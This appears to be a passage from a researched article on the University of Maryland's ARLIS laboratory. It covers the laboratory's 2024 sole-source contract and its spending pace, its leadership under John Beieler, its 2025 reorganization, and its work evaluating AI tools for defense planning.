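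The university named Craig Lawrence interim executive director. Lawrence had joined ARLIS in 2019 as a research scientist and ran one of its mission areas. Before that, Lawrence, like Regli, had worked at DARPA, managing five programs worth more than $180 million. The university planned to start a formal search that fall, and in June 2024 it chose John Beieler, the intelligence community's chief artificial intelligence officer, according to the University of Maryland's *John Beieler Named Executive Director of UMD’s Applied Research Laboratory* (2024).

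## The 2024 contract and the laboratory since

Washington Headquarters Services (WHS) awarded the University of Maryland a second main contract for ARLIS in May 2024, numbered HQ0034-24-D-0003, with a ceiling of $500 million. As in 2017, WHS held no competition and received one offer. The University of Maryland's *UMD Awarded New Contract Worth Up to $500 Million* (2024) describes an initial year and four more at the government's option. Offices can place orders until 14 May 2029, according to HigherGov's *HQ003424D0003*.

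The government evidently exercised the first option, because it was still placing orders in November 2025. The second option would have been due in May 2026, two months after the latest available update to the contract record.

In its award notice, which Defense Daily reproduced, the Pentagon calls this the "primary sponsor contract" and asks for research on human and social systems, on applied artificial intelligence (including tools that automate people's work or help them do it), and on advanced computing and other new technologies. These fields closely match the three core competencies in ARLIS's 2024 report, although ARLIS calls the one that covers artificial intelligence "intelligent human-machine systems". The notice does not mention language, although as recently as February 2021 Washington Headquarters Services had listed linguistics and language acquisition first among the center's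 competencies.

Defense offices can place orders under the contract, but ARLIS gives differing accounts of whether other agencies can. According to ARLIS's *Work With Us*, the contract is also open to the intelligence agencies and "other interested federal agencies". In its 2025 report, ARLIS instead tells offices outside the Defense Department to seek their own sole-source contracts. Both could be true if a civilian agency can pay a defense contracting office to place the order for it, but ARLIS doesn't explain the difference.

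### Between the two contracts

The first contract's stated completion date was 30 June 2023, almost eleven months before the second began. According to ARLIS, the university and its sponsor spent nearly two years on the renewal, so they must have started around mid-2022. The renewal should have included the sponsor's five-year review of the center, but the review's findings do not appear to be public.

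Existing orders kept the laboratory working in the meantime, since work on them can continue after a contract's ordering period ends, though offices can no longer place new ones. One order, for the Pentagon's program on 5G and later wireless networks, could originally run until March 2024. The government extended that to June 2028 and cut the order's potential value from $5.0 million to $4.6 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003418D0005-HQ003423F0269*. There is no sign of a separate bridge contract.

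New work was probably harder to arrange. The earliest order under the new contract is dated 31 July 2024, according to Federal Compass' *HQ003424D0003*, so government offices may have gone about a year without a main contract for new orders.

ARLIS reported that its awarded funding nearly doubled in the first half of the university's fiscal year 2025 compared with the same months a year earlier. The university's fiscal year starts in July, so those earlier months fell in the gap between contracts. Some of the increase therefore probably came from delayed work.

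### The ceiling and the spending

In its 2024 report, ARLIS described the new $500 million ceiling as "more than double that of the previous contract and over five times the original". The first comparison is slightly wrong, since the new ceiling is 1.9 times the previous contract's final ceiling of $257 million. The second is correct if the original ceiling was $92 million, which makes the new one 5.4 times as high. HigherGov, however, gives a starting figure of $142 million, which would make it only 3.5 times as high.

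ARLIS also said it was "on track to reach the $500M ceiling" within five years, because the government had awarded nearly 10% of that amount in seven months. At that pace, the total after five years would be less than $430 million.

Spending has since been much slower. The government had obligated $76.1 million by 12 March 2026, the latest figure available, according to HigherGov. That was 15% of the ceiling after 36% of the contract's term, or about $42 million a year. At that rate, the total would reach roughly $210 million by May 2029. To reach the ceiling by then, the government would have to obligate more than $130 million a year from March 2026.

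The orders' potential value gives a more favorable picture. If the government exercised every option and funded every order in full, the existing orders would come to $155.5 million, or 31% of the ceiling. ARLIS would then be only a little behind schedule. But offices often don't order everything they could. Under the first contract, orders with a potential value of $227.6 million had received $176.7 million by March 2024, according to HigherGov. (HigherGov's summary of the new contract also describes $82.5 million as obligated, but its detailed figures show this to be the current value of the orders.)

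Federal Compass lists 18 orders under the new contract up to 20 November 2025, with obligations of about $69 million.

| Placed by | Orders | Funds obligated |
|---|---|---|
| WHS | 9 | $31.6 million |
| Air Force | 3 | $28.4 million |
| DARPA | 3 | $5.5 million |
| Navy | 2 | $3.0 million |
| Special Operations Command | 1 | $0.9 million |

One Air Force order, from 12 December 2024, accounts for $27.1 million of this. ARLIS made its forecast around then, so it was extrapolating from a period that included by far its largest order. The eight orders from 2024 have received $52.2 million, and the ten from 2025 only $17.1 million. The newer orders have had less time to receive money, but the difference is large.

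DARPA supplied 40% of the laboratory's funding in 2022 but placed orders worth only 8% of this total. It may still be paying for work under older orders or separate agreements, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that it has reduced its support for ARLIS. WHS also places orders for other Pentagon offices, so some of the money in its orders may not have come from the primary sponsor.

### Total funding and staff

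ARLIS's own totals are much higher. Its 2025 report lists more than $360 million obligated and about $445 million awarded in funding since 2018. The two main contracts account for about $253 million of the obligations.

The totals need not match, because ARLIS has sources of money besides the main contracts. Agencies outside the Defense Department can use their own contracts, and ARLIS counts private organizations among its sponsors. ARLIS's totals may also include grants, subcontracts and classified awards that public contract records leave out. The available record of the first contract dates from March 2024, so it misses anything the government has since added to orders that were still running. ARLIS doesn't break its totals down by contract, so it isn't possible to tell how much each of these factors contributes to any difference.

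The award totals from different years may not be comparable either. When Regli left, the university's leaders cited $188 million, almost exactly the $187.7 million that HigherGov lists in orders under the first contract, so they had probably counted only that contract. If so, the $445 million in the 2025 report includes more than that contract, and part of the apparent jump since 2023 comes from the change in what ARLIS counted.

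In calendar year 2025, ARLIS received $37 million through nine new contracts and $25 million for existing work. The total from all sources, $62 million, is well below the $100 million a year that the main contract alone would need to average to reach its ceiling.

ARLIS also reports having worked with about 100 sponsors since it began. It counts directorates and program offices separately, so the number of agencies is smaller.

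A table of how long employees have been at the university adds up to 248 people. That seems to include students, because the table lists 62 people as new to the university, the same as the total of 7 staff, 22 faculty and 33 students ARLIS says it added that year. Earlier counts also varied. *Executive Director*, a profile by the recruitment firm Isaacson, Miller for the search that followed Regli's departure, gives "more than 100 employees", while ARLIS counted more than 200 in 2024.

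Of the 248 people, 162 had been at the university for less than five years. Only 38 had been there for ten years or more, long enough to have worked at CASL under Weinberg or May, and some of them must have come from other parts of the university.

According to The Diamondback, the October 2025 settlement of discrimination claims over CASL's 2018 dismissals totaled $500,000, of which about $433,000 went to the plaintiffs' lawyers, $56,283 to Zanaki Renibe and $10,700 to Duane Shaw. Both plaintiffs had objected to the dismissals. Shaw had also alleged exclusion from projects, and Renibe had alleged racial slurs at work. The university responded that the events dated from 2018 and that it admitted no liability.

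### John Beieler

The university announced John Beieler's appointment on 27 June 2024, a month after the new contract, and he started on 23 September. Craig Lawrence, the interim director, became his deputy.

Beieler has a doctorate in political science but made his career in machine learning. He did research at Johns Hopkins University's center for human language technology, then managed programs at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. His work there covered language technology and the vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence, according to ARLIS's *John Beieler, PhD*. From 2019 he was director of science and technology in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. As the intelligence community's first chief artificial intelligence officer, he also coordinated work across its 18 organizations, according to the University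 of Maryland.

Regli's former agency had become ARLIS's largest customer. Beieler came from the intelligence agencies, which had supplied only 7% of the laboratory's funding in 2022. ARLIS has not published a comparable figure for the years since he arrived, so it is unclear whether his connections have brought in more work from those agencies.

Beieler signed the 2025 report, and both ARLIS and the University of Maryland Division of Research's *John Beieler* list him as executive director. By July 2026 Heather McMahon, a former senior intelligence and counterintelligence officer, was deputy executive director, according to *Heather McMahon*, her contributor biography in War Room, the Army War College's online journal. It is unclear whether she replaced Lawrence or ARLIS has two deputies.

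### The reorganization of 2025

Until 2025 ARLIS had three divisions, one for each core competency. It then turned the division for human and social systems into Operational Innovation & Information and set up the Maryland Institute for Quantum Applications as a fourth. The other two are Advanced Computing & Emerging Technologies and Intelligent Human-Machine Systems.

The renamed division still employs social scientists and linguists, but ARLIS added two mission areas, information warfare and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available material). In one project for the Pentagon's research office, the division is using large language models to create artificial populations whose members are meant to respond to events or messages as real people would, so that planners could test decisions on them. ARLIS promises "scientifically valid" tools, but its summary includes no comparison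 between the simulated people and real ones, and the project's value depends on that comparison.

The division for advanced computing also does some traditional engineering. For the Navy's new Columbia-class submarines, it tested whether manufacturers could make parts directly from digital design data, and modeled maintenance schedules to keep the submarines available for longer. Another team builds software to help officials decide which documents to classify or declassify. ARLIS says the federal office that oversees classification featured this work in its annual report to the President.

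The quantum institute assesses which quantum technologies could be useful to defense and intelligence agencies, and what security risks they bring. It is the headquarters of the Capital Quantum Benchmarking Hub, a partnership between DARPA and the State of Maryland to test quantum technology. It also works on SEQCURE, an Air Force program on the security of quantum computers. On 10 March 2026, the quantum computing company IonQ announced that it was joining ARLIS in that work, according to Intelligence Community News' *ARLIS*. ARLIS offers the government independent evaluations of commercial quantum products, so its conflict-of-interest rules are especially important when it works with a company that sells such products.

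In the same year, ARLIS absorbed the university's National Foreign Language Center, with its ten faculty and two staff, and made it a mission area for language training, assessment and analysis. Richard Brecht, the first director of ARLIS's predecessor, CASL, had come from the center. The merger did not restore language to the central place it had at CASL. The twelve people who transferred make up about 5% of ARLIS's workforce.

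### Testing artificial intelligence

ARLIS had tested other organizations' software for Project Maven by 2021, and it now does such testing regularly. The federal description of the 2024 contract lists "AI assurance support services" as its first example of what offices have ordered. AI assurance means gathering evidence that a system will perform reliably and safely in the setting where people will use it.

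The best-described project concerns software for military command. The Pentagon wants to link the information and decisions of all its services, an effort it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It is adding artificial intelligence to the planning systems. Testing the software alone can show how often its answers are right, but not whether it helps a headquarters make better or faster decisions.

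For the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and other sponsors, ARLIS built a system that collects the logs planning software already produces as people use it. The system turns these logs into measurements of the software's performance and its effect on the operation. Some programs don't record enough, so ARLIS also works with open-source programmers to develop tools that record what the software and its users do.

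ARLIS then maps the steps of the work in a knowledge graph, a searchable network that links people, software and procedures. With test data attached to the graph, researchers can simulate how an operation would run with the new tool. The simulations are meant to find problems early and reduce the number of expensive live tests.

For example, an AI tool might draft supply plans in two minutes instead of an hour. If the logs recorded officers spending 50 minutes correcting each draft, the tool would save only eight minutes per plan. Even that saving might make no difference if the next office approved plans only once a day. A conventional accuracy test would not measure the correction time or the wait for approval.

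By 2025 ARLIS was running this kind of analysis on Advana, the Pentagon's shared data platform, and had given the Joint Staff reusable evaluation tools, according to ARLIS. It was also working with universities in its INSURE consortium on simulations to identify risks earlier in a system's development.

ARLIS produced a standard method for comparing commercial tools for open-source intelligence, including those based on large language models. ARLIS reports that defense and intelligence programs now use the method. It has not published its test scores for these products or an example of a system that an agency rejected or changed because of the tests, so outsiders can't judge how much the testing has influenced what the government buys.
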